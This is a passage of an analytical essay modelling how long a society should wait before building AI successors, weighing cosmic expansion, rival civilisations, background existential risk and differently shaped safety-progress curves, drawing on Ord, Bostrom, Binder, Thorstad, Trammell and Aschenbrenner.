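| Antimatter | 99 percent | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion |

Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, which is one reason their totals are lower than Ord's. The fusion programme, the most demanding of the three, would use all the swarm's energy for six hours. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take up to 11,400 years. At Ord's loss rate, a delay that long would lose only about two millionths of the reachable galaxies.

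Nobody has built anything like these machines. The plan assumes that humans will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that they can automate any task that can be performed. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that their claim to be conservative may be weakest on the efficiency of the fission rocket. If such settlement turned out to be impossible, those who wait would lose nothing to cosmic expansion, because they could never have settled the galaxies it put out of reach.

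The table also suggests that speed matters far more than an early start. Going from 50 to 99 percent of light speed brings about 36 times as many galaxies within reach, whereas leaving a million years late loses one in 5,000. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out when waiting for a faster ship pays off. A ship that leaves d years later at speed v₂ still overtakes one travelling at v₁ over a distance L if

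L (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

On a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, a gain in speed of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait. Stopping on the way can also help, because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe. A probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86 percent farther if it stops every billion years to build up speed again, which puts more than six times the volume within reach.

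This is some reason not to hurry the launch, but little reason to delay building AI successors. They could presumably design better engines than people can and decide for themselves when to leave.

### Neighbours

So far we have assumed that the galaxies are empty and that only the expansion of space puts them out of reach. If other civilisations are also spreading, a civilisation that starts late loses territory to them as well.

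Suppose two civilisations D light years apart expand towards each other at the same fraction f of the speed of light, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If they start together, they meet halfway. If one starts a year late, the meeting point moves f/2 light years towards it. With neighbours like this on every side, the late civilisation loses a fraction 3 × (f/2) ÷ (D/2) = 3f/D of a territory that would have had a radius of D/2. Ord has proposed the same rough rule, with D as the average distance between civilisations.

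If civilisations are a billion light years apart and spread at close to the speed of light, each year of delay loses about one part in 330 million, some 15 times the loss from cosmic expansion alone. The loss reaches one in a million only if civilisations are about 3 million light years apart. That is roughly the distance between neighbouring large galaxies, so the clustering of galaxies would then affect the result considerably. Ord thinks it more likely that no other civilisation is within reach.

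Robin Hanson and his co-authors take the opposite possibility seriously in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They divide aliens into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy, and quiet ones, which fail to do at least one of these things. Their simple model of loud aliens, which they call "grabby", is meant to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. On this account, if loud aliens fill space early, any species that sees an empty sky must have evolved before they arrived, and the empty sky we see now is temporary.

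The absence of visible civilisations is also poor evidence that none is coming. Ord shows that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would become visible only when its frontier was halfway to Earth. A faster one would give even less warning. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also argues that the evidence against conspicuous expanding civilisations does not rule out machines that spread quietly.

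Another civilisation could also end the wait much sooner than cosmic expansion would. If one a billion light years away set out for Earth today at nearly the speed of light, it would arrive in about a billion years. Any society still waiting would then have no territory left to claim, and might not survive.

On the total view, however, losing a galaxy to others matters only insofar as they would create less value there than our own successors would. If the neighbours would fill it with equally good lives, a late start loses no value there. The same is true of rival groups from Earth. Sandberg finds that when two groups from the same species race for the universe and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources takes everything, which might tempt the weaker group to launch early and in secret. A society that waits could lose the whole reachable universe to such a rival, but no value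 would be lost if the rival used it equally well.

### Claiming early and using late

Some physicists and philosophers have argued that successors should reach galaxies as early as possible but wait an extremely long time before using them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer equivalent of hibernation. They propose it as a reason why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may already have claimed their territory and be waiting for the universe to cool.

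The argument depends on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Any computer has to erase bits now and then, if only to correct errors, so a given store of energy allows more computing in colder surroundings. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to a minimum of roughly 10^-30 degrees, and a unit of energy could then support about 10^30 times as much computation. If valuable lives could run on computers, almost all of a galaxy's value might come from using its energy late.

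Sandberg and colleagues note that the temperature floor also avoids Koopmans's paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge, because a civilisation gains nothing more by waiting once the temperature stops falling. They suggest that it might even start using its resources after about 270 billion years, because below a certain temperature quantum effects, rather than heat, limit error correction.

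Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physics behind this argument. In their view, computers ultimately use up negentropy, a system's remaining capacity to become more disordered. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky. The universe today is full of hot and cold objects, and a civilisation can run an engine between two of them and pass its computers' disorder to the colder one without releasing heat into space. Waiting would not make that process more efficient.

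They accept that waiting would eventually be worthwhile, but only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Even then, they argue, falling temperatures would give it another reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including the parts that look useless. The sleeping civilisations that Sandberg and colleagues describe also expand first and then wait. Both sides therefore agree that a civilisation should claim resources early, though they disagree about when it should use them.

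The loss rate c depends on when a civilisation reaches galaxies, and may hardly depend on when it uses them. If so, one in 5 billion is a better guide to c than one in 4 billion, the figure for starlight. The aestivation hypothesis gives no reason to delay AI successors, because any gain from cold surroundings goes to civilisations that have already secured their galaxies.

The distinction also suggests that people might send out simple self-copying machines to secure distant galaxies, and build the successors only once it was safe to do so. If this worked, delaying the successors would lose far fewer galaxies, and c could fall close to zero. But the probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe carry an AI able to run an industrial programme alone, billions of light years from anyone who could correct it. Building and releasing such probes might amount to building successors, with much of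 the same risk.

### If dark energy changes

All these figures assume that dark energy stays constant. In 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the positions of millions of galaxies, reported hints that dark energy may be weakening. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) includes the caveat that its conclusions about which distant events can still affect each other could change if w had another value.

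Ord also considers other values of w. If w lies between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates, only a finite number of galaxies are reachable, and the results stay roughly similar. If w is above −1/3, the acceleration stops and no galaxy is permanently out of reach, so delay would lose nothing to expansion. However, most matter might decay before anyone arrived, and other civilisations would eventually claim whatever they reached first. If dark energy weakened, waiting would therefore put fewer galaxies out of reach, and if it weakened enough, the deadline of 150 billion years would disappear.

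If w is below −1, the expansion would instead grow so violent that it tore apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, in what cosmologists call the Big Rip. A civilisation would then have a fixed end date, and possibly much less time than the standard model allows. When Ord was writing, measurements put w within about 10 percent of −1, which allowed values on either side.

### How long these losses allow people to wait

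Under the standard cosmological model, expansion will eventually make it impossible to travel beyond the Local Group, and until then each year of waiting puts a very small fraction of the reachable galaxies out of reach. For a society whose risk from building AI successors is already low, the exchange-rate rule gives the acceptable delay for each rate of loss.

| Source of the loss | Yearly loss | Delay worth a cut of 1 percentage point | Delay worth a cut of one in a million |
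|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies passing out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years | 5,000 years |
| The same, if successors live on starlight | 1 in 4 billion | 40 million years | 4,000 years |
| Neighbours 1 billion light years apart | 1 in 330 million | 3.3 million years | 330 years |
| Neighbours 3 million light years apart | 1 in a million | 10,000 years | 1 year |

The last row assumes a universe far more crowded than anyone has observed. Even then, a gain in safety of one percentage point would make up for a delay of ten thousand years. A society with no other reason to hurry could therefore wait longer than recorded history if waiting made building appreciably safer.

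Physical losses also have little influence on the best date to build if safety work goes well. In the earlier example of a risk that halves every century, the best date comes after about 940 years at a loss rate of one in a million, and after about 2,170 years at one in 5 billion. The second rate is 5,000 times lower, but the risk needs only roughly twelve more halvings to fall by the same factor. If astronomers had the loss rate wrong by a factor of a thousand, a society in this position would misjudge the date by only about a thousand years.

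## Dangers that build up during the wait

A society that waits 50 million years to make its AI successors one percentage point safer has to survive for 50 million years. It would lose little to cosmic expansion in that time, but a war, an engineered disease or an asteroid could destroy it long before then. The simple model has so far set this background risk, h, at zero. If h is as high as one in a thousand per year, the longest worthwhile wait for a society facing a 10 percent building risk drops from 500 million years to about a century.

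### The danger of staying and the danger of leaving

A state risk is the danger of remaining in a vulnerable condition, while a transition risk, or step risk, is the danger of leaving it. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. Asteroids pose a state risk because, unless people can deflect them, the cumulative chance that a large one hits Earth rises with every year of exposure. A transition risk arises only once the transition begins, and in general it doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

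In the model, h is a state risk and r, the building risk, is a transition risk. The same technology can pose both. Inventing nuclear weapons was a single step, but the danger of nuclear war has lasted ever since. So h includes the lasting dangers from earlier inventions, and it may rise when new inventions arrive.

Bostrom objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is perfectly safe. He prefers the analogy of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but the disease could kill him first. He also expects the background danger to grow as powerful technologies other than AI emerge.

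Someone who cares only about the probability of a great future has to count the risks of waiting as well as the risk of building, because a plague that kills everyone in year 50 prevents that future as surely as a failed launch does. Bostrom's maxim "Minimize existential risk!" therefore no longer implies endless waiting, as it seemed to when building was the only existential risk in the model. Even a planner who doesn't care how many galaxies become unreachable should stop waiting when another year adds more danger than it removes.

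### When another year stops helping

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimalist model of this choice. In the model, a successful launch ends the background risk and secures the great future, while a failed launch destroys everything. The only thing that counts before the launch is whether humanity survives to make it.

If the background risk is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−ht). Let p(t) = 1 − r(t) be the chance that successors built at t turn out well. The chance of reaching the great future is then

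P(t) = e^(−ht) p(t).

Writing p′ for the rate at which p rises, the rate of change of P is

P′ = e^(−ht) (p′ − hp).

This is positive as long as

p′/p > h.

Waiting helps while the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a good launch is larger than the yearly background risk. The best time to build is when the two rates are equal. If a year of safety work would raise the chance of success from 90 to 90.9 percent, a proportional gain of 1 percent, it is worth waiting if that year's background risk is below 1 percent.

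Now suppose that the building risk falls at a constant rate k, so that r(t) = r(0)e^(−kt). Then p′ = kr, and setting kr/(1 − r) equal to h gives the risk at which building becomes right:

r = h / (h + k).

In Binder's example, the risk from building falls by 10 percent a year (k) and waiting carries a danger of 0.1 percent a year (h), so people should build once the building risk is down to 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or about 1 percent. Starting from a building risk of 10 percent, they would reach that level in 23 years. Their chance of reaching the great future would be 96.7 percent, compared with 90 percent if they built at once. Waiting until the risk was one in a million would take 115 years and lower the chance to about 89 percent, slightly worse than not waiting.

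People can easily misjudge how the speed of safety work affects the wait. The table keeps the background risk at 0.1 percent and the initial building risk at 10 percent.

| Yearly rate at which building risk falls (k) | Risk at which to build | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.2 percent | 8 years | 99.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.0 percent | 23 years | 96.7 percent |
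| 2.5 percent | 3.8 percent | 38 years | 92.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 9.1 percent | 10 years | 90.05 percent |
| 0.9 percent or less | 10 percent or more | none | 90 percent |

The best wait is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate pace, because fast progress finishes the work early and very slow progress doesn't justify the danger of waiting. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a model that counts only people alive today, where the danger that builds up is mostly their own deaths from age and disease.

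A government may also use a higher h than humanity as a whole should, because it can lose a war that the species would survive. If it puts its own yearly risk of destruction at 1 percent and the building risk falls by 10 percent a year, it will be willing to build at a risk of 9 percent, nine times the level that is best for humanity. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk if it lowered the building risk enough for such a government to build, but not enough to make building right for everyone. This can happen only if, without the technique, others would have used the extra time to restrain the government or make building safer still. Otherwise the government would have built anyway a few years later, at a risk of 9 percent.

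### The longest worthwhile wait

Background risk also puts an upper limit on delay, by the same reasoning as the cosmic loss rate did. However good the safety work, building after T years succeeds with a probability of at most e^(−hT), which must be greater than p(0), the chance of success today. Taking logarithms gives

T < ln(1/p(0)) / h.

With a building risk of 10 percent and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the limit is 0.105 ÷ 0.001, or about 105 years. The limit is 693 years if the building risk is 50 percent, and 10 years if it is 1 percent. Even if successors built today had a 99 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the limit would be about 4,600 years.

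A constant yearly risk rules out endless waiting more firmly than cosmic expansion does, because it eventually reduces the chance of survival to practically nothing, whereas expansion leaves the galaxies of the Local Group within reach for as long as they last. As long as the yearly risk h stays above some positive level, it is therefore right to build eventually, however dangerous building may be, because any chance of success is better than none. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the years before the launch have no value. Bostrom's model for existing people gives those years value, and in that model it is best never to launch if the building risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it.

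The cosmic loss rate c can go back into the model too. The chance of success is then multiplied by 1 − cT, and for any wait that is short by cosmic standards the rule becomes

p′/p > h + c.

The two rates add. At one in 5 billion per year, c is five million times smaller than a background risk h of 0.1 percent per year, so it has no practical effect on the date unless h is extremely low. When the building risk is already low, the exchange rate also changes from d/c to roughly d/(h + c). With h at 0.1 percent, cutting the building risk by one percentage point is then worth about ten years of delay instead of 50 million, and cutting it by one in a million is worth about nine hours.

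The background risk during the wait undermines the second premise of the five-step argument, that any cut in building risk is worth the delay it takes. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, waiting is justified only while research lowers the building risk by about 0.1 percentage points a year. That can't continue for more than a thousand years, even if the building risk starts at 100 percent.

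A waiting society also has to prevent anyone else from building successors carelessly. Any yearly chance that someone does so and causes a catastrophe has the same effect as adding it to h.

### How large the background risk is

The firmest estimates are for natural dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) work from how long humans have already survived instead of adding up the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other hazards, since any such list might leave out something nobody has thought of. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were μ, the chance of surviving t years would be e^(−μt), so a long record of survival makes high values of μ very hard to believe.

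*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been roughly one in a million, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that rate almost certainly too high. A yearly risk of one in 87,000 would have left a one in ten chance of surviving, which gives a less cautious limit. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers that limit to one in 870,000.

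One objection is that only surviving species can do this calculation. If science takes a very long time to develop, every species that studies its own past will find a long record of survival, even if most such species died young. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this with four models of how long the development takes. In the simplest, where the ability to make such observations arises by chance at a constant rate, the correction always less than doubles the limits. This is because, if extinction were very likely each year, the survivors would mostly be species that developed science quickly, so their histories would be short. The correction can become large only if development takes nearly the same long time in every case, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

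Their method can't estimate the risk from dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear and biological weapons, for which there are only judgements. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, cites two of the best known. In 2020 Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19 percent for human extinction by the same date. Spread evenly over the years remaining, both come to about 0.23 percent a year. But both include the danger from AI, which the model already counts in r, so h should be lower. If AI made up half of Ord's total, the rest would be about 0.11 percent a year.

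That is close to the 0.1 percent a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume for the present day. They chose it to match a widely cited figure from Stern in 2007, so it isn't independent evidence. The real figure may be lower. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. But h also covers disasters that leave people alive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

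In 2014, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, an obstacle thought to prevent nearly all planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. If that obstacle still lies ahead of us, the background risk may be much higher than it looks. Failed AI successors would be a poor candidate for the filter, since they might well spread through space themselves. But the filter may just as well lie in the past, such as at the origin of life.

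The next table shows what each value of h would mean for a society that faces a 10 percent building risk. The last column uses the earlier example in which that risk halves every century.

| Background risk per year | Multiple of the cosmic loss rate | Longest worthwhile wait | Best date if building risk halves every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (natural, from genus *Homo*) | 5,700 | 92,000 years | after 920 years |
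| 1 in 87,000 (natural, from *Homo sapiens*) | 57,000 | 9,200 years | after 590 years |
| 1 in 14,000 (natural, very cautious limit) | 360,000 | 1,500 years | after 330 years |
| 1 in 1,000 (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) | 5 million | 105 years | now |
| 1 in 440 (Ord's total, AI included) | 11 million | 46 years | now |

When cosmic expansion was the only loss from waiting, the best date in this example was more than 2,000 years away. At a background risk of 0.1 percent, safety work that halves the building risk every century is too slow to justify any wait. The first three rows give upper limits on natural risks, so natural dangers alone might allow a much longer delay. How long to wait depends almost entirely on the human-made risks, which nobody can measure.

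Uncertainty about h makes little difference to the longest worthwhile wait unless building is very dangerous. If h is equally likely to be 0.2 percent or zero, a society with a 10 percent building risk should wait at most 112 years, compared with 105 years if h is known to be 0.1 percent. With a building risk above 50 percent, waiting indefinitely would be better than building now, because there is an even chance that the world is already safe. Background risk would then set no limit on the wait.

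### If successors don't end the danger

In the model, a successful launch reduces the background risk to zero. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect a large reduction. Superintelligent advisers could predict the likely consequences of major decisions, help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. A civilisation spread over many stars would also be safe from any disaster confined to one planet. But a conflict between successors might be as dangerous as one between nuclear powers, and it might reach much farther.

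Let h₁ be the yearly risk that remains after a successful launch, and let a year under the successors be worth m times as much as a year of waiting. The future after a successful launch then lasts 1/h₁ years on average, and is worth m/h₁ years of waiting. If the value of the waiting years counts as well, the risk at which building becomes right is

r = (h − h₁/m) / (h + k).

When h₁ is zero, this is Binder's rule. If successors only halved the danger and made life no better, so that h₁ = h/2 and m = 1, the threshold in his example would fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the best wait would grow from 23 to 30 years. If they neither reduced the danger nor improved anything, the threshold would be zero and it would never be right to build. But successors who settled even one galaxy could make m enormous, and then h₁ would barely affect the best wait.

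A persistent existential risk would greatly affect how much is at stake. Thorstad argues that people who believe this risk is high often undermine their own case that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in every century. Humanity would then survive, on average, another 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = 4 centuries. Making the present century perfectly safe would raise this to 5. If the risk were only 2 percent, it would raise the average from 49 to 50, again a gain of one century. A higher risk doesn't make a safe century more valuable in this simple model, and Thorstad finds that pessimism about risk tends to weaken the case across a range of other models.

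The argument for caution is vulnerable to this objection because a future with a persistently high yearly risk is unlikely to last long enough to be astronomically valuable. To maintain that the stakes are astronomical, the argument's defenders have to hold that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad considers that a questionable empirical assumption.

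It need not be likely, however. If there were only a 1 percent chance that successors would bring lasting safety, the expected value of the future would still be at least 1 percent of an astronomical number. That factor would apply equally to every building date, so it would cancel out when comparing dates, just as V did. Thorstad's point therefore bears mainly on how much anyone should sacrifice for existential safety, and much less on how long to wait. But it does mean that defenders of a very long wait must explain what will make the world safe. If successors are what will make it safe, the world remains in danger until they are built, so the wait should be short.

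### Becoming safe without successors

Humanity might instead be able to make itself safe first. Better defences against disease, fewer nuclear weapons and settlements on other planets could lower h without any AI successors. Ord uses the term "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. A civilisation that reached it could safely take its time.

Suppose that h starts at 0.1 percent and halves every 50 years. The yearly risks then add up to about 0.072, so the chance of surviving them all is e^(−0.072), or 93 percent. For a society with a 5 percent building risk, the longest worthwhile wait is about 90 years, because after that its chance of having survived the wait drops below the 95 percent chance it would have had by building at the start. For a society with a 10 percent building risk, the chance of surviving the wait never falls as low as 90 percent,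 so only cosmic expansion limits the wait, to about 160 million years.

The year-by-year rule can mislead in such a case. Suppose again that the building risk starts at 10 percent and halves every century. Waiting one more year would slightly lower the chance of success, so a society that looked only one year ahead would build at once. After 50 years, the chance would have fallen from 90 percent to 89.6 percent. But the background risk is falling faster than the building risk, so the chance eventually rises, returning to 90 percent after a century and reaching 93 percent after a thousand years. The best date is again more than 2,000 years away, as it was without background risk.

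The annual risk h must not only approach zero but fall fast enough for its total over time to stay finite. If an annual risk of 0.1 percent fell in proportion to 1/(100 + t), it would be one in ten million after a million years. But the chance of surviving that long would be about 40 percent, and it would keep falling towards zero. For a society with a 10 percent building risk, the longest worthwhile wait would be 187 years.

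### Growth and the path of risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why risk might rise and then fall. In their basic model, the yearly risk of a human-made catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing, the risk stays at some positive level forever, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. They write that returning to the world of 1924 might lower the yearly risk, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other hazards of the last century again. Moving quickly through the dangerous levels of technology reduces total risk if safer levels lie beyond them.

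The basic model doesn't guarantee that they do, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and the planner accepts risky technologies as they arrive. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends a growing share of output on safety. Risk first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve some economists use to describe pollution in developing economies.

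Long-term survival is possible in this model only if two conditions hold. Safety measures must be effective enough that people could lower the risk by putting all the gains from new technology into them. The value of extra consumption must also fall steeply enough as people get richer, which means that γ, the parameter economists use to measure this steepness, must be greater than 1. At γ = 1 the risk still falls towards zero, but only in proportion to 1/t, so catastrophe remains certain.

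In the illustrative simulation, γ is 1.5 and the yearly risk is 0.1 percent today and begins to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving from today on is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead ten years on the same path would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points by skipping ten years of risk. If h followed this curve, a society with a 10 percent building risk could wait at most about 75 years for its successors. Waiting forever for perfectly safe successors could be better than building now only if building today carried a risk above 35 percent.

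Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model reached a similar conclusion differently. A comment under the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that its results rested mainly on the assumption that research into safety technologies lowers risk exponentially and quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft, and believe that the new model withstands the criticism. The new model still assumes a planner who responds sensibly to danger on behalf of the whole world.

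Their case for faster growth doesn't directly support building AI successors soon, because it concerns speeding up all technology in balance. They accept that holding back a particular dangerous technology while others advance may well reduce risk. They also treat transition risks separately. If each new experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, its timing doesn't change the total risk, but permanent stagnation can lower that risk by avoiding the most advanced experiments.

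That benefit has to be weighed against the dangers that already exist. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the best rate stays positive even where faster experimentation is more dangerous, "as long as there is any state risk at all". A society could act on that result and still postpone building AI successors if its other technologies kept making it safer. If they stopped doing so, or if only the successors could reduce the remaining risk, each further year of waiting would have to lower the risk of building them by enough to make up for another year of exposure to the existing dangers.

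## How the gain from further safety work shrinks

Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it reduces risk enough, and even a large risk may barely fall with another year of research. Suppose the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. If the building risk is 5 percent and another year of research would lower it only to 4.99 percent, with even smaller gains after that, people should build now. If the building risk is 1 percent and another year would halve it, they should wait.

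The marginal gain from safety work is how much one more year of it lowers the risk of building AI successors. This gain must eventually become smaller than any fixed loss from delay, and how soon that happens depends on the shape of the risk curve. We assume that the work people do while they wait lowers the risk. If it didn't, waiting would only lose value, and people should build either at once or never.

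### Three curves that start alike

Consider three ways in which a building risk of 10 percent might fall over t years:

- exponential: r(t) = 0.1e^(−0.1t)
- hyperbolic: r(t) = 0.1 / (1 + t/10)
- logarithmic: r(t) = 0.1 / (1 + ln(1 + t/10))

All three curves start by falling at one percentage point a year. On the exponential curve, the risk halves every seven years. On the hyperbolic curve, the first halving takes 10 years, the second 20 and the third 40. On the logarithmic curve, the first halving takes 17 years, the second 174 and the third about 11,000.

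By Binder's condition, people should build when the yearly fall in risk, divided by the chance of success, equals the yearly loss from waiting. Take the hyperbolic curve and suppose that the only loss is Ord's one part in 5 billion a year from cosmic expansion. The chance of success is by then so close to 1 that it drops out, which leaves

0.01 / (1 + t/10)² = 0.0000000002.

So (1 + t/10)² is 50 million, which makes 1 + t/10 about 7,071 and t about 71,000 years. The table shows the best wait for each curve at three levels of loss, with the remaining risk from building in brackets.

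| Risk curve | Cosmic loss only | Background risk of 1 in 87,000 a year | Background risk of 0.1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 177 years (1 in 500 million) | 68 years (1 in 8,700) | 23 years (1.0 percent) |
| Hyperbolic | 71,000 years (1 in 71,000) | 285 years (0.34 percent) | 22 years (3.1 percent) |
| Logarithmic | 2.8 million years (0.74 percent) | 393 years (2.1 percent) | 17 years (5.0 percent) |

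When waiting loses almost nothing, the best wait depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. It ranges from under two centuries to almost three million years, even though all three curves begin in the same way. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the best waits are all within about six years of each other, and their order is reversed. The curve with the slowest progress now has the shortest wait, because its yearly gain soon falls below the yearly risk.

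The longest wait in the table also reduces the risk very little for most of its length. On the logarithmic curve, the risk is 2.9 percent after a century, 1.8 percent after a thousand years and 1.3 percent after ten thousand. The remaining 2.7 million years lower it by only about half a percentage point more. That reduction is still worth waiting for if cosmic expansion is the only loss, since the entire wait puts only one in 1,800 currently reachable galaxies out of reach.

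Nobody could tell early on which curve they were following, because after five years the three risks would be 6.1, 6.7 and 7.1 percent, and no estimate of the risk from AI is accurate to within half a percentage point. At a background risk of 0.1 percent, not knowing the curve hardly matters, because a society that waited 20 years would come within a tenth of a percentage point of the best possible chance of success on any of the three.

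If cosmic expansion is the only source of loss from waiting, guessing wrong about the rate of safety progress matters more, and building too early is the worse mistake. A society that assumed exponential progress and built after 177 years would face a 2.5 percent risk if progress was actually logarithmic, whereas waiting longer could have reduced the risk to 0.74 percent. A society that made the opposite mistake would lose one galaxy in 1,800. This is a fair argument for a very long wait, but only for a society that can expect to be safe from all other dangers for millions of years.

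### A risk that never goes away

All three curves approach zero. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues for a permanent ban on superintelligence, holds that nobody can ever completely remove the risk from such systems. That claim would not surprise safety engineers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes standard practice in industries such as nuclear power, where engineers eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the others, and are left with some risk that no design can remove. A nuclear plant, for example, always has some chance of a radioactive spill. Whoever is responsible for the plant then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

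It may seem that a permanent risk would call for permanent caution. To see why it doesn't, suppose that the building risk again starts at 10 percent and first falls by one percentage point a year, but levels off at 2 percent:

r(t) = 0.02 + 0.08e^(−0.125t).

The best waits for the three levels of loss are now 142, 54 and 19 years, compared with 177, 68 and 23 on the exponential curve that falls to zero. They are shorter because research can remove only 8 percentage points of risk instead of 10, and it removes them sooner. If the risk levelled off at 9 percent, the best waits would be 18 years with cosmic loss only and less than three years with a background risk of 0.1 percent. The part of the risk that never goes away is the same at every building date, so it gives no reason to build later.

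A risk that safety work can't remove can be a reason not to build at all. Suppose that humanity without successors could achieve 97 percent of the value of a good future with them. If the risk from building can't fall below 2 percent, and delay loses very little, people should build once the risk is close to that level. If it can't fall below 5 percent, they should never build successors, a choice called permanent relinquishment. Continuing to postpone the decision doesn't help in either case. So Yampolskiy's claim supports a permanent ban only together with a second claim, that a future without successors is worth more than the gamble of building them.

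When people don't know whether a risk can be reduced, waiting to find out can be worthwhile, but the gain comes from the chance that it can be.

### When the system exists but nobody has launched it

Smooth curves leave out the point at which researchers can start studying the actual system they are worried about, instead of weaker predecessors. Bostrom includes this change in the multiphase model in his 2026 paper. Before the system exists, safety researchers work on theory and on techniques that they hope will apply to it. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, fix the problems they find, and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a "safety windfall" at this stage, followed by slower progress as the easier problems run out.

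In one of his scenarios, the system is available from the start and safety work goes through four stages. The last column shows how the risk of building the system would change if it started at 20 percent.

| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 0.3 years | 70 percent | 13.9 percent |
| Rapid progress | 1 year | 25 percent | 10.5 percent |
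| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5 percent | 8.1 percent |
| Slow progress | No end | 2 percent | Falls by about 0.16 points in the first year |

The best pauses in this scenario end exactly when one stage gives way to the next. Bostrom finds that people should launch at once if the risk starts at 1 percent, after 3.6 months if it starts at 5 percent, after 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and after 6.3 years at 80 percent or more. The gain from waiting drops sharply at those points, so a wide range of starting risks leads to the same best pause.

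These pauses are short partly because Bostrom counts only people alive now, who age while they wait, and discounts later years of life by 3 percent a year. In the simple model, with a background risk of 0.1 percent, a starting risk of 20 percent and the same schedule, the best pause is 33 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 4.7 percent. With a background risk of 1 in 87,000, the best pause is about 250 years, and with cosmic loss only, it is about 800 years. Most of that time is spent in the slow final stage, which Bostrom's planners would rarely enter.

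Bostrom's advice to hurry until the system exists and pause afterwards also depends on whose interests count. Suppose the system is five years away, safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a year in the meantime, and people could skip those years. With a starting risk of 20 percent, Bostrom's best plan is to skip all five and then pause for 1.3 years. In the simple model, with a background risk of 0.1 percent, people should keep the five years. Doing so raises their chance of success from 92.2 to 92.9 percent, because the early work is more productive than the slow final stage it replaces.

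The multiphase model assumes that the system can do no harm of its own until people launch it. But keeping such a system around may be dangerous, and nearly finished versions may be dangerous in other hands. Bostrom models this possibility by doubling the death rate during the pause, which cuts the best pause for a 20 percent risk from 1.3 years to about half a year. The simple model is even more sensitive, since a background risk of 1 percent a year during the pause would cut the best pause from 33 years to 1.3.

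### Letting the evidence decide

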